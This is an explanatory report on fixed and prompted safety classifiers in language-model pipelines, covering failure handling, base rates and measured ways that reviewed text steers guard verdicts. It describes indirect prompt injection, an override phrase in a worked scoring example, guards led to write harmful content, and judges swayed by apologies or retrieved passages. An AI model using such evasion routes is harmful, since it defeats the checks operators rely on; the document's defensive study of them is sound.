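# Deterministic, non-promptable safety classifiers in language model pipelines

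## What does a guard do, and what does screening every request require?

A guard is a component of a language model service that inspects a request or an answer and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Engineers also call it a guardrail model, a moderation model or a safety classifier. It works alongside the main model, which converses and carries out tasks. Some guards are themselves language models that read a written policy and reason about it. Others are fixed classifiers, whose makers settle the policy before deployment. A fixed classifier takes no instructions and maps text to a score or to a label from a closed list. The argument for using one is that the same text always gets the same verdict, nothing written in the text can change the guard's task, and outsiders can check the record. However, harm often depends on meaning and context, which larger models tend to judge better.

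### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks an online pharmacy's assistant which cold remedies she can take with her blood-pressure tablets, and includes a link to a web page. The service fetches the page and combines it with her message, the earlier conversation and the pharmacy's standing instructions. An input guard reads either her message or all of this text and computes a harm score, say 0.03. The pharmacy blocks anything above 0.5, so the verdict is "allow" and the main model writes an answer. An output guard then reads the answer, usually together with the question, and returns a second verdict before the customer sees anything.

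If either verdict had been "block", the service would still have had to choose an action. It could have shown a stock refusal, asked her to rephrase, handed the conversation to a pharmacist, or logged the event and let the text through. The verdict and the action are separate decisions, and separate programs often make them. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also distinguishes deciding whether to allow access from enforcing that decision.

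Many services run only one of the two guards. An input guard stops an attack before the main model spends any computation on it, and an output guard catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA. Some guards can score the request and the answer in one call, so screening both need not double the work.

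Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a request worded to make the main model produce something that its training or its operator's rules would otherwise have it refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a play. Prompt injection puts instructions in text that the main model should treat only as material. The user may type these instructions (direct injection), or they may arrive inside a document, an email or a web page (indirect injection). For example, the page behind the pharmacy customer's link might contain a line in white type that tells the assistant to recommend one particular brand.

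Guards classify text in different ways. The simplest guard is a rule list, a program that searches for forbidden words or patterns. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, describe rule-based detectors of personal data as highly precise on structured items such as phone numbers but weak on names and free-form addresses, which depend on context. A word-frequency classifier counts words and short phrases and adds up weights learned from labelled examples; it ignores word order except within those phrases. An encoder classifier uses an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into numbers, from which the classifier computes a label. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder classifier. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, it computes the probability that a single prompt is an injection or jailbreak attempt and labels the prompt benign or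 malicious.

The remaining kinds use a decoder, a model that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A generative guard is a language model fine-tuned to write a safety verdict as text. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, writes separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess other text. Artificial Analysis used two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models this way, with a short instruction it wrote itself. A reasoning guard is a generative guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this, applying a policy that the operator supplies at the time of use.

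### Three requirements and an older idea

A guard is deterministic if it always gives the same verdict for the same input, model version and settings. It is auditable if its operator records and versions enough for another party to reproduce a verdict and measure the guard's errors.

Resistance to being prompted is harder to define, and "non-promptable" has no standard meaning. A guard is promptable if instructions in its input can change its task or criteria. It is steerable by the input if the text under review can change the verdict for reasons unrelated to whether that text breaks the operator policy, meaning the rules the deploying organisation wants to enforce. A guard that is not promptable can still be steerable by the input.

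Computer security researchers faced a similar problem half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the findings of a panel working for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a user with legitimate access who writes programs that subvert the operating system from inside. A barrier around the machine would not stop such a user. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's owner is allowed to use and how.

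Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its checks are meaningless. The system must always invoke it; if it is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because the system can't be certified unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in all cases. In the second volume, Anderson equated this last condition with being able to prove the mechanism correct. He judged one commercial operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large.

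NIST still lists the reference monitor as a control, in nearly the same words. Its glossary entry for the *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint", which includes guards. So guards can fairly be compared to reference monitors, and the requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked applies directly to them.

The requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof carries over to guards only if tampering is defined more broadly. On Anderson's machine, tampering meant altering the mechanism's code or tables. An attacker can change the behaviour of a guard that follows instructions without altering any of its stored numbers, because the suspect text and the guard's instructions arrive through the same channel. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents (language models that act through software tools), applies this reasoning to safety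 rules in the main model's prompt. Such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data, and the data can override it however carefully the rule is worded. The monitor therefore has to be outside the model. The study adds that this is not sufficient, because a second model that serves as the monitor also receives text that the agent controls.

The analogy fails at the third condition. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million learned parameters, which is small for a current guard. Its size makes verification hard, but the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle. A patient engineer could verify the short program that multiplies the parameters together, but would have nothing to check the result against. A reference monitor uses a table that specifies which users have which type of access to which files, but no such table exists for harmful sentences. Even a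 proof that a classifier computes its function correctly would not show that the function gives the right answer on the next request.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a partial alternative to testing classifiers on lists of texts. Its method defines harm as a region in the classifier's internal representation space, the numbers into which the model turns a text, and checks mathematically whether the classifier labels every point in that region harmful. All the toxicity classifiers it examined, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, had holes, which are points in the harmful region that the classifier would let through. A hole may not correspond to any sentence that someone could write, and a proof that there are no holes would cover only the region someone had defined. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a classifier is reliable between the points where people have tested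 it.

That leaves testing by attack, which Anderson thought little of. The "tiger teams" of his day tried to break into systems to expose weaknesses, and he observed that when such a team fails, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown. This limit always applies to learned guards. Measurement is the best available substitute for proof, and it depends on determinism and auditability. Last month's error rate applies today only if the guard is unchanged and returns the same verdicts on the same inputs, and an outsider can check the rate only with a record of what ran.

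*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) tries to recover the original guarantee for agents by removing the learned model. Its monitor checks every tool call, uses no model in the decision, depends on a single string of text and can replay past decisions from a ledger. Its decisions are reproducible, but the paper acknowledges that it verifies only a matcher of surface patterns, which an adversary can evade, and that the monitor is only partly tamper-proof. A second difficulty appears in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), which places a small deterministic check after any statistical gate so that a compromised gate cannot grant anything on the forbidden list. A small program can be proved to follow its rules, but people write those rules, and verifying the check will not reveal a mistake in the list.

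### What running on every request adds

A guard that screens every request delays every request, including the great majority that needed no screening. Artificial Analysis calls this a tax on every request. A service can hide the delay from an input check by running the check while the main model runs. The delay from an output check is harder to hide, because many chat services show an answer as the model writes it, and a guard that must read the whole answer first forces the service to hold the text back. Operators therefore need a latency limit, which should sensibly cover the slowest requests as well as the average. Minko and colleagues report the time within which 99% of requests finish under load. A latency limit favours small models, since in their single-request test an encoder took 0.019 seconds and WildGuard took 0.744.

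Once there is a limit, some requests will exceed it. Guards also crash, and a generative guard can write something that the surrounding program cannot parse as a verdict. The service needs to decide in advance whether to fail open in these cases, letting the request through unscreened, or fail closed, blocking it. Failing closed follows the classic advice of Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which was to use "fail-safe defaults" that deny access unless permission has been given. But failing closed lets anyone who can overload the guard shut down the service, while failing open lets them switch off the screening. Even if only one check in a thousand fails, a service with a million requests a day will leave a thousand of them unscreened or unanswered.

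While a guard is down, the pipeline could keep running in a limited form. Its operator could answer requests with prepared texts or switch off the tools that can do damage. For failures of audit logging, NIST mentions similar alternatives to a full shutdown, namely a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with reduced capability.

Full coverage requires the guard to see the same text as the main model, after the same decoding and without truncation. This is simple to state but easy to get wrong, and the guard cannot ensure it by itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which specifies a check that high-risk AI actions must pass before they run, states that the specification cannot establish that every path to an effect goes through the check, so this remains an assumption about the deployment.

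If the input guard reads only the customer's message, the line in white type on the pharmacy's web page reaches the main model without inspection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this gap with chosen parameters, not measurements. In its example, direct injections succeed 40% of the time against the main model alone and 6% of the time once an input classifier and an output filter are in place. Indirect injections succeed 80% of the time against the main model alone. Adding the input classifier lowers this only to 76%, because the classifier cannot see retrieved content, and adding the output filter lowers it to 42%. The arithmetic assumes that the layers err independently. If the same wording defeats both the main model and the guard, more attacks will succeed than the arithmetic predicts.

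A second gap opens if the service decodes or decompresses text after the guard has checked it, because the main model then reads a different text from the one the guard approved. This can happen with percent codes in web addresses, HTML codes or compressed attachments. Giving the guard and the main model the same decoded text closes this gap, but does not deal with ciphers that the main model can decode by itself.

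Long requests create a third gap, because a guard that reads at most 512 tokens and silently drops the rest will pass a request with a harmless opening, whatever follows. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a compact generative guard, describes behaviour beyond a verified length of 40,960 positions as unspecified. That limit is generous, but an attacker can write a request that exceeds it. The production system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) rejects requests over the limit before the guard runs. The stated reason is to protect speed and hardware use, but the rule also prevents any unread text from getting through. It turns few people away, since most requests there are under 1,000 tokens. An operator whose customers paste in contracts would have to split the text and score each piece, which gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece,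 up to 6% of harmless six-piece documents would be blocked.

### Score, threshold and the rarity of harm

Most fixed classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the guard blocks the item. Choosing the more likely of two labels, as Prompt Guard 2 does by default, amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of harmful items that the guard catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it blocks.

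Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its guard has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The guard blocks 10,890 requests, of which 900 are harmful, so its precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) is about 8%. Precision is this low despite 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the guard wrongly blocks 9,990 of them. For half of its blocks to be right at the same recall, the guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%.

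Comparisons of guards usually lead with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, F1 is 0.15. Like precision, F1 depends on how common harm is in the test set, so the same guard can have very different F1 scores on different test sets.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
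| 7% | 87.1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 |

Public test sets are near the top of this table. Of the three that Artificial Analysis averaged, XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts out of 450, and ToxicChat, drawn from real traffic to a public chatbot demo, has about 7% toxic prompts. An operator can use F1 scores from such sets to rank guards on those sets, but not to predict what share of future blocks will be mistakes.

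Recall also means little without the false-positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two encoder classifiers for prompt injection on data from sources absent from their training. Deepset's classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but also blocked 82.4% of harmless prompts. On the imagined service, that would mean rejecting about 823,000 harmless requests a day. ProtectAI's classifier had a false-positive rate of 4.2% but caught only 8% of indirect injections. With a prompted judge, changing the prompt's wording can shift this balance much as changing a threshold does, but less predictably. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

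A guard's false-positive rate depends on the data it is tested on. On harmless answers, the guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* had a rate of 4.3% on one test set and 56.3% on another. An operator therefore has to measure the rate on the pharmacy's own customers, and for the whole pipeline, because a harmless exchange must pass every guard. In the illustrative model of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, input and output guards together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

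How the service responds to a block matters as much as any of these rates. A precision of 8% is very poor if the service refuses every blocked request, because it then turns away eleven innocent customers for every attacker it stops. The same figures are fairly good if blocked requests go to a slower, better guard for review, since that guard has to read only about 1% of the traffic to see 90% of the harmful requests.

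## Why can text under review steer a guard that follows instructions?

A prompted judge needs both the operator policy and the text under review, and it receives them as one text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) prints the template used for five guards. It first instructs the guard to check the user's messages for unsafe content. It then lists sixteen forbidden categories, presents the conversation, and requests a verdict on the last message alone, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. Markers show where the categories and the conversation begin and end. In the pharmacy, a program would paste the customer's question about cold remedies between the conversation markers and pass the whole string to the guard.

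### A single channel

The guard splits the string into tokens and looks each one up in a single table, which supplies a vector, the list of numbers that represents the token in all later arithmetic. The word "safe" therefore starts with the same vector in the policy as in the customer's message. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages. The guard also encodes each token's position in the string, but the position doesn't identify who wrote the token.

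Next, the vectors pass through layers of attention, the operation by which a language model lets each position draw on the others. At each position the model computes a weight for every token it can see. The weights add up to one, and the new vector is the weighted sum of what those tokens contribute. At the position where the guard writes its verdict, that sum has two parts:

new vector = Σ over policy tokens (weight × contribution) + Σ over reviewed tokens (weight × contribution)

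After many layers, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The verdict is normally whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" has the higher probability. The text under review must affect the vector, because a guard that gave the text no weight could not judge it. Text can therefore raise the probability of "safe" through the same mechanism by which a recipe for poison raises the probability of "unsafe".

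Delimiters and training change the weights. A model trained on many examples of marked-off text usually treats such text as material to judge. But the markers are tokens too, so they add their own contributions to the sum without restricting those of other tokens. A service should strip forged markers from incoming text, but the genuine ones still only influence the computation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

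Databases can enforce a hard boundary between data and instructions. A website that pastes a visitor's search term straight into a database command is open to SQL injection, in which the visitor types a fragment of the command language and the database executes it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the search term separately, so the database engine never interprets the term as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against expecting the same fix for language models. He argues that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, or marking which text is data, adds the distinction on top of a technology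 that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

That argument favours only some alternatives to a prompted judge. David C counts attempts to detect injections among the overlays. He wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model, which is the purpose of a fixed classifier that screens text.

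Chat models label each stretch of text with a role, such as system, user or tool, to mark where it came from, and their makers train them to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal vectors which role it has assigned to a token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that only the label differed. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Style outweighed the label in all four models tested, with the probes still putting the probability of "user" at 76–88% on average and never putting "tool" above 20%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes rated the planted command least like user text, and 70%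 of the time where they rated it most like user text.

Two of those four models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which Artificial Analysis and She and colleagues used as judges. The probes measured who seemed to be speaking, so applying their results to how a judge weighs a policy is an inference, though a fairly small one. For Llama Guard 3 and 4, two of Meta's generative guards, She and colleagues used a template that puts everything, including the policy, in a single user turn, so role labels don't separate the policy from the reviewed text.

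Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect protection. If a detector must tell from a vector alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, and both are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of vector never coincide and 0 if they have the same distribution, so any overlap leaves some error. Training cannot remove that error, because it covers a finite number of wordings and there are practically unlimited ways to encode the same meaning.

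The proof is sounder at the first layer than at later ones. Instruction text and user text share words, so their vectors in the lookup table must overlap, but the proof assumes that they also overlap in deeper layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured distance between the two kinds of text rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. This shows partial separation, but such a distance cannot establish overlap. More important for an operator, a proof that perfection is impossible doesn't give a failure rate. Two small models both refused all five kinds of injection tested in the paper.

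### Three ways to move a verdict

Text under review can steer a guard in three ways. It can contain instructions addressed to the guard, which the guard follows instead of the operator's. Without addressing the guard, harmless surrounding text or a change of style can also change its verdict. Finally, someone can search for a small change of wording that exploits a feature the guard has learned, so that the guard classifies a harmful text as safe.

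Of the three failures, only instructions addressed to the guard require a promptable guard. A fixed classifier's architecture gives it no task that a sentence could replace, so it scores these instructions like any other text, though they may still change the score. The other two failures can affect any model that has learned from examples. The classifiers examined in *Beyond Red-Teaming* took no instructions and still had holes. The argument about finite training also applies to them, since it concerns unseen wordings and doesn't depend on an operator's prompt. Replacing a judge with a fixed classifier therefore closes one of three routes, and the value of doing so depends on how often attackers succeed by each.

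The evidence on direct instructions is mixed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models fine-tuned as safety judges, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, on 100 answers, half of them harmful. Adding a bare request for a "safe" verdict to the answers made each judge miss at most one more of the 50 harmful answers. Researchers have overridden prompted judges in other published tests, though, and general-purpose models may be more vulnerable as judges than fine-tuned ones.

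A guard can also answer a harmful request instead of classifying it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts and found that two, from NVIDIA and IBM, could be led to write harmful content when they should have blocked the request. Only guards that generate text can fail this way, because a component that can only return a number cannot write a reply.

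### Harmless documents

The fullest measurements of the effect of innocent context come from She and colleagues. They studied retrieval, which means fetching documents relevant to a request and adding them to the prompt, as the pharmacy's service does with a web page. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models, which they prompted to act as judges. All the guards ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. The researchers gathered 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets and had each guard judge every request once alone and once with the five English Wikipedia passages that best matched its wording. The passages contained nothing malicious, and adding them did not make the requests any less harmful.

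Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. The rate of change ranged from about 3% to 24% across guards. Llama Guard 4 was the worst, and nine in ten of its changes went from right to wrong. So out of every 100 harmful requests, it let through about 22 that it had caught without the passages, and caught about two that it had missed.

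The researchers also tested the guards on answers. Eight models wrote 54,179 answers to the requests with passages attached, and each guard judged every answer twice, once seeing the request with the passages and once without. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. The answers had no labels, so the researchers examined 150 of the changes by hand and judged 64% of them to be for the worse. The guards' stability ranking also differed from the one for requests, with gpt-oss-20b dropping from second most stable to least stable.

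Length does not seem to be the main cause, since a single passage produced most of the effect and ten produced only a little more. Random passages affected some guards less than relevant ones did, but affected Llama Guard 4 more. The best clue comes from a further 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because they look alarming. Adding passages changed about 14% of those verdicts, but only a third of the changes were for the worse, and false alarms fell overall. Encyclopedia prose apparently pushes a guard towards "safe" whatever the request, which reduces false alarms but also makes the guard miss more harmful requests.

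The pharmacy's input guard has to read the web page to catch an instruction planted there, but reading the page makes its verdict on the customer's message less reliable. With any kind of guard, an operator can score the message and the page separately to avoid mixing them, but this creates more chances for a false alarm. She et al. tested no fixed classifier, so their results are not evidence that one would have been steadier on the combined text.

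In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, three of them built for safety work, 194 prompts containing slang or events too recent for the models to know. Attaching an explanation that belonged to a different prompt did not noticeably lower the judges' F1 scores. This is compatible with She and colleagues' result. The irrelevant context here was a short explanation of a term, whereas She and colleagues added five passages of at least 1,000 characters each. Alloula, Licini and colleagues also measured F1 over the whole set, which can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. An operator who wants to know whether a guard is stable therefore has to count changed verdicts.

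### An apology in front of the same answer

The style of an answer can change a judge's verdict without adding any information. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models from five families as prompted judges. Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of answers to them. For each pair, a judge chose the safer answer or declared a tie.

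In one test, the judge compared two copies of the same answer, one of which had an added superficial feature. The feature was an opening apology, a fake citation, a closing offer of further help, or a longer wording with the same meaning. The change left the harmful content in place, so the right verdict was always a tie. The researchers recorded the altered copy's net win rate, which is 0 for a judge without bias and 100 for one that always picks the altered copy. In a second test, closer to real use, they compared answers from two different models and measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added the feature to its answers.

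They also reran the judges on identical input at temperature 0 and counted the votes that changed. The table shows those counts beside the results for the apology.

| Judge | Votes changed on a rerun | Net preference for the copy with an apology | Shift in win rate from an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 97 | 15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 66 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 76 | 12 |
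| Command R | 1.6% | −49 | −8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 67 | 10 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | 39 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.0% | 40 | 5 |

Mistral 8x7B, in the last row, repeated every vote exactly and still preferred the copy with an apology by 40 points. A guard can therefore be deterministic and still be steered by its input, in which case it makes the same mistake every time. If some judges change a few per cent of their votes when rerun on identical input, the 3% change that the retrieval study measured after adding documents may contain a good deal of noise, though a 24% change is too large to be explained that way. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant add that votes change when a judge finds the two answers almost equally safe, and that overall win rates moved by less than one point.

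The judges probably prefer apologies because, in their training data, apologies accompany refusals and refusals are safe. If so, they have learned to recognize a sign of safety rather than safety itself. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese test set for judges, notes a similar weakness in dedicated guard models, which may misjudge answers that combine a refusal with unsafe help. The other features had smaller effects, some of them unexpected. Most judges counted fake citations against an answer, and padding hardly mattered in the realistic test.

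The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. They also compared pairs of answers, whereas a guard judges one text at a time. The largest bias in the realistic test was a preference for whichever answer came first or second, which reached 29 points in one judge. That bias can't affect a guard that sees a single answer, but apologies and tone still can. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the 100 answers as narrative, human annotators gave every rewritten answer the same label as before. But the share of harmful answers missed rose from 12% to 36% for one judge, from 50% to 70% for another and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. Only 50 of the answers were harmful, so the largest of these changes amounts to 12 answers and the exact sizes are uncertain.

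### When the guard misses what the model misses

If the guard is a language model, it may fail on the same attacks as the model it protects. Suppose the main model fails on 5% of attacks and the guard misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of attacks get past both. But independence is a strong assumption when the two models share an architecture and much of their training text. An operator needs to know the guard's miss rate on the attacks that beat the main model. If that rate is 80%, then 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% get through, eight times as many.

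The guard's overall miss rate does not reveal the problem. Here are 1,000 attacks under the unfavourable assumption:

| | Guard misses | Guard catches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks that beat the model | 40 | 10 |
| 950 attacks that the model resists | 60 | 890 |

The guard still misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, or 10%, but most of the attacks it catches would have failed anyway. It stops only a fifth of the attacks that beat the main model, whereas an independent guard would have stopped nine-tenths. In principle, the difference is simple to measure by collecting those attacks and running the guard on them alone.

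In a post on its website, the security company Lakera objects to language model judges mainly on the grounds that a judge is vulnerable to the same attacks as the model it protects, and so is not a separate defence. It recommends purpose-built classifiers that do not follow instructions. Lakera sells a defence of that kind, and the post gives no figures for how often a judge and a main model fail together. Some overlap is likely because both models follow instructions, but the 80% above is an illustration, not an estimate. An attack that beats the main model could even be less likely to beat the guard, if the contrived text it needed made it easier to detect. A fixed classifier may also share failures with the main model if their developers trained both on the same public collections of attacks, because both may then miss whatever those collections lack.

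### What training and separation achieve

Defenders of judges can accept all of this and reply that the problem is a matter of degree. Developers can train a judge on attacks, keep the policy and the reviewed text in separate roles, and restrict the output to a fixed format.

Training does work against familiar attacks. In the agent tests by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one, which failed 26% of the time. The fine-tuned judges also resisted a bare request for a "safe" verdict. Training may work less well against unfamiliar attacks. The most accurate guard in Young's comparison, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, but with a gap of 57 points, the public score predicts little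 about performance on unpublished attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* found the same weakness in fixed classifiers, using data from unfamiliar sources. Training on known attacks is thus a limited defence for both kinds of guard, and gives no reason to prefer either.

If the probe results carry over to judges, separating roles helps less than one would expect from the labels. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one attempt to make the separation firmer. It wraps every instruction and every piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier, and trains the model to carry out only the instruction named in an explicit call. The model still learns to respect the blocks from examples, so the training makes it more likely to do so but does not guarantee it. Pant and colleagues are more hopeful about designs that attach a permanent mark of origin to each token's vector.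 By their own reasoning, however, marking a token's origin does not stop the token from contributing to the sum. The designs clearly outside the scope of their proof are those that process the two texts separately or leave the decision to a program outside the model.

If the service accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" as output, the guard cannot answer the request instead of judging it, and the surrounding program can always parse the verdict. But this restriction does not stop the text under review from influencing which word the model picks, so an attacker can still obtain the wrong verdict.

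Extra effort at judging time has brought small gains. When She et al. set gpt-oss-120b to reason at length, its rate of changed verdicts fell by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. On the same setting, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about a fifth of cases. When they rewrote the prompt to tell the guards to ignore retrieved passages, fewer verdicts changed for three of the five guards on requests and for all five on answers, but on requests the share of changes for the worse rose in four of the five. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with a jury of three judges chosen for opposite biases, which was steadier than the individual judges. The jury still favoured answers containing apologies, and a service that used it on every request would pay for three verdicts each time.

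The reply therefore holds for attacks that resemble the training data, and for operators who can tolerate an error rate they have measured. But the prompt still does not reliably stop the text under review from influencing the judge, and it gives the operator less control than it seems to. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of safety in the judges' instructions, the judges mostly kept applying the definition they had learned in training.

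One benefit of the shared channel is that an operator can explain a new word to a judge on the day it appears, whereas a fixed classifier has to be retrained first. When the same researchers attached the right explanation to each prompt containing new slang, the judges' F1 scores rose by 0.06 on average, and some smaller models matched much stronger ones.

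## When is a classifier non-promptable?

A workable but nonstandard definition is that a classifier is non-promptable if it meets three conditions. First, it receives only the text under review at run time, with no policy text, because its developers already fixed the policy in its weights or rules. Second, its verdicts always come from a fixed list. Third, no stage of its training rewarded it for following instructions in a text.

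Each test rules out one way a prompted judge can fail. If the input contains no policy, an attacker has no policy to redefine. If the output can only be a label or a score, the guard cannot write the harmful answer, as two guards did in Young's tests. The training test is needed because a model can pass the other two and still follow instructions in its input. For example, a developer might fine-tune a chat model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" with no written policy in its input. The model's earlier training rewarded complying with requests, and a few thousand labelled examples may not have removed that tendency.

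An engineer can apply the policy and output tests by reading the program that calls the guard. For the training test, the engineer has to rely on what the model's makers have documented about its training. This test is also a matter of degree, because even a decoder trained only to predict the next word of web pages has processed many requests followed by compliance, and will have learned to continue some texts that way.

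### Rules and word counts

A rule list passes all three tests because it only searches for patterns. It searches an instruction to ignore the rules the same way it searches any other text. However, a rule that looks for card numbers would probably miss one spelled out in words.

A word-frequency classifier computes

score = w·x + b

where x lists how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in the text, w lists the learned weights of those words, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Take a vocabulary of four words with invented weights: "ignore" 1.5, "previous" 0.8, "instructions" 1.2 and "tablets" −1.0, with b = −2. The guard blocks anything above 0.5.

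| Text | x | Score | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the previous instructions. | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.82 | Block |
| Can I ignore the previous instructions for my tablets? | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 | Block |
| Forget what you were told earlier. | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0.12 | Allow |
| Ignore the previous instructions. Tablets, tablets. | (1, 1, 1, 2) | −0.5 | 0.38 | Allow |

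The classifier followed no instructions in these four texts, but it misclassified three of them. It blocks a customer's reasonable question, misses an attack that uses different words, and lets an attacker offset suspicious words by repeating a harmless one. Each word adds the same amount to the score regardless of the words around it, so no sentence can change how the classifier weighs the rest of the text. For the same reason, the classifier can distinguish the customer from the attacker only by counting the words each one uses.

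### An encoder with fixed labels

An encoder classifier replaces the word counts with a vector that depends on the whole text:

h = Enc(x), label = argmax Wh

Here x is the text as a sequence of tokens, and Enc turns it into h, a list of several hundred numbers. The matrix W has one row for each label, and multiplying that row by h gives the label's score. Argmax picks the label with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the scores are 0.4 for "benign" and 1.9 for "malicious", softmax gives "malicious" a probability of 0.82.

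*Prompt Guard 2* describes a classifier of this kind. The classifier's first version had a separate label for injections, which Meta removed in the second. Changing the labels requires a new version. A customer's message can't add a row to the weight matrix W or change its values.

The message can, however, change h. Encoders use attention, so the contribution of "ignore" depends on the words around it. An encoder can therefore learn to distinguish ignoring the instructions on a packet of tablets from ignoring an assistant's instructions. For the same reason, an added sentence can change how the encoder represents the rest of the text.

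Encoders are generally not trained to follow instructions. DeBERTa-v3, the base model for many guards, is first trained to detect words that another model has replaced in ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples to make a guard. In an injection detector's training data, instructions aimed at a model are labelled as attacks, so an instruction to return "benign" should raise the malicious score if it resembles those examples.

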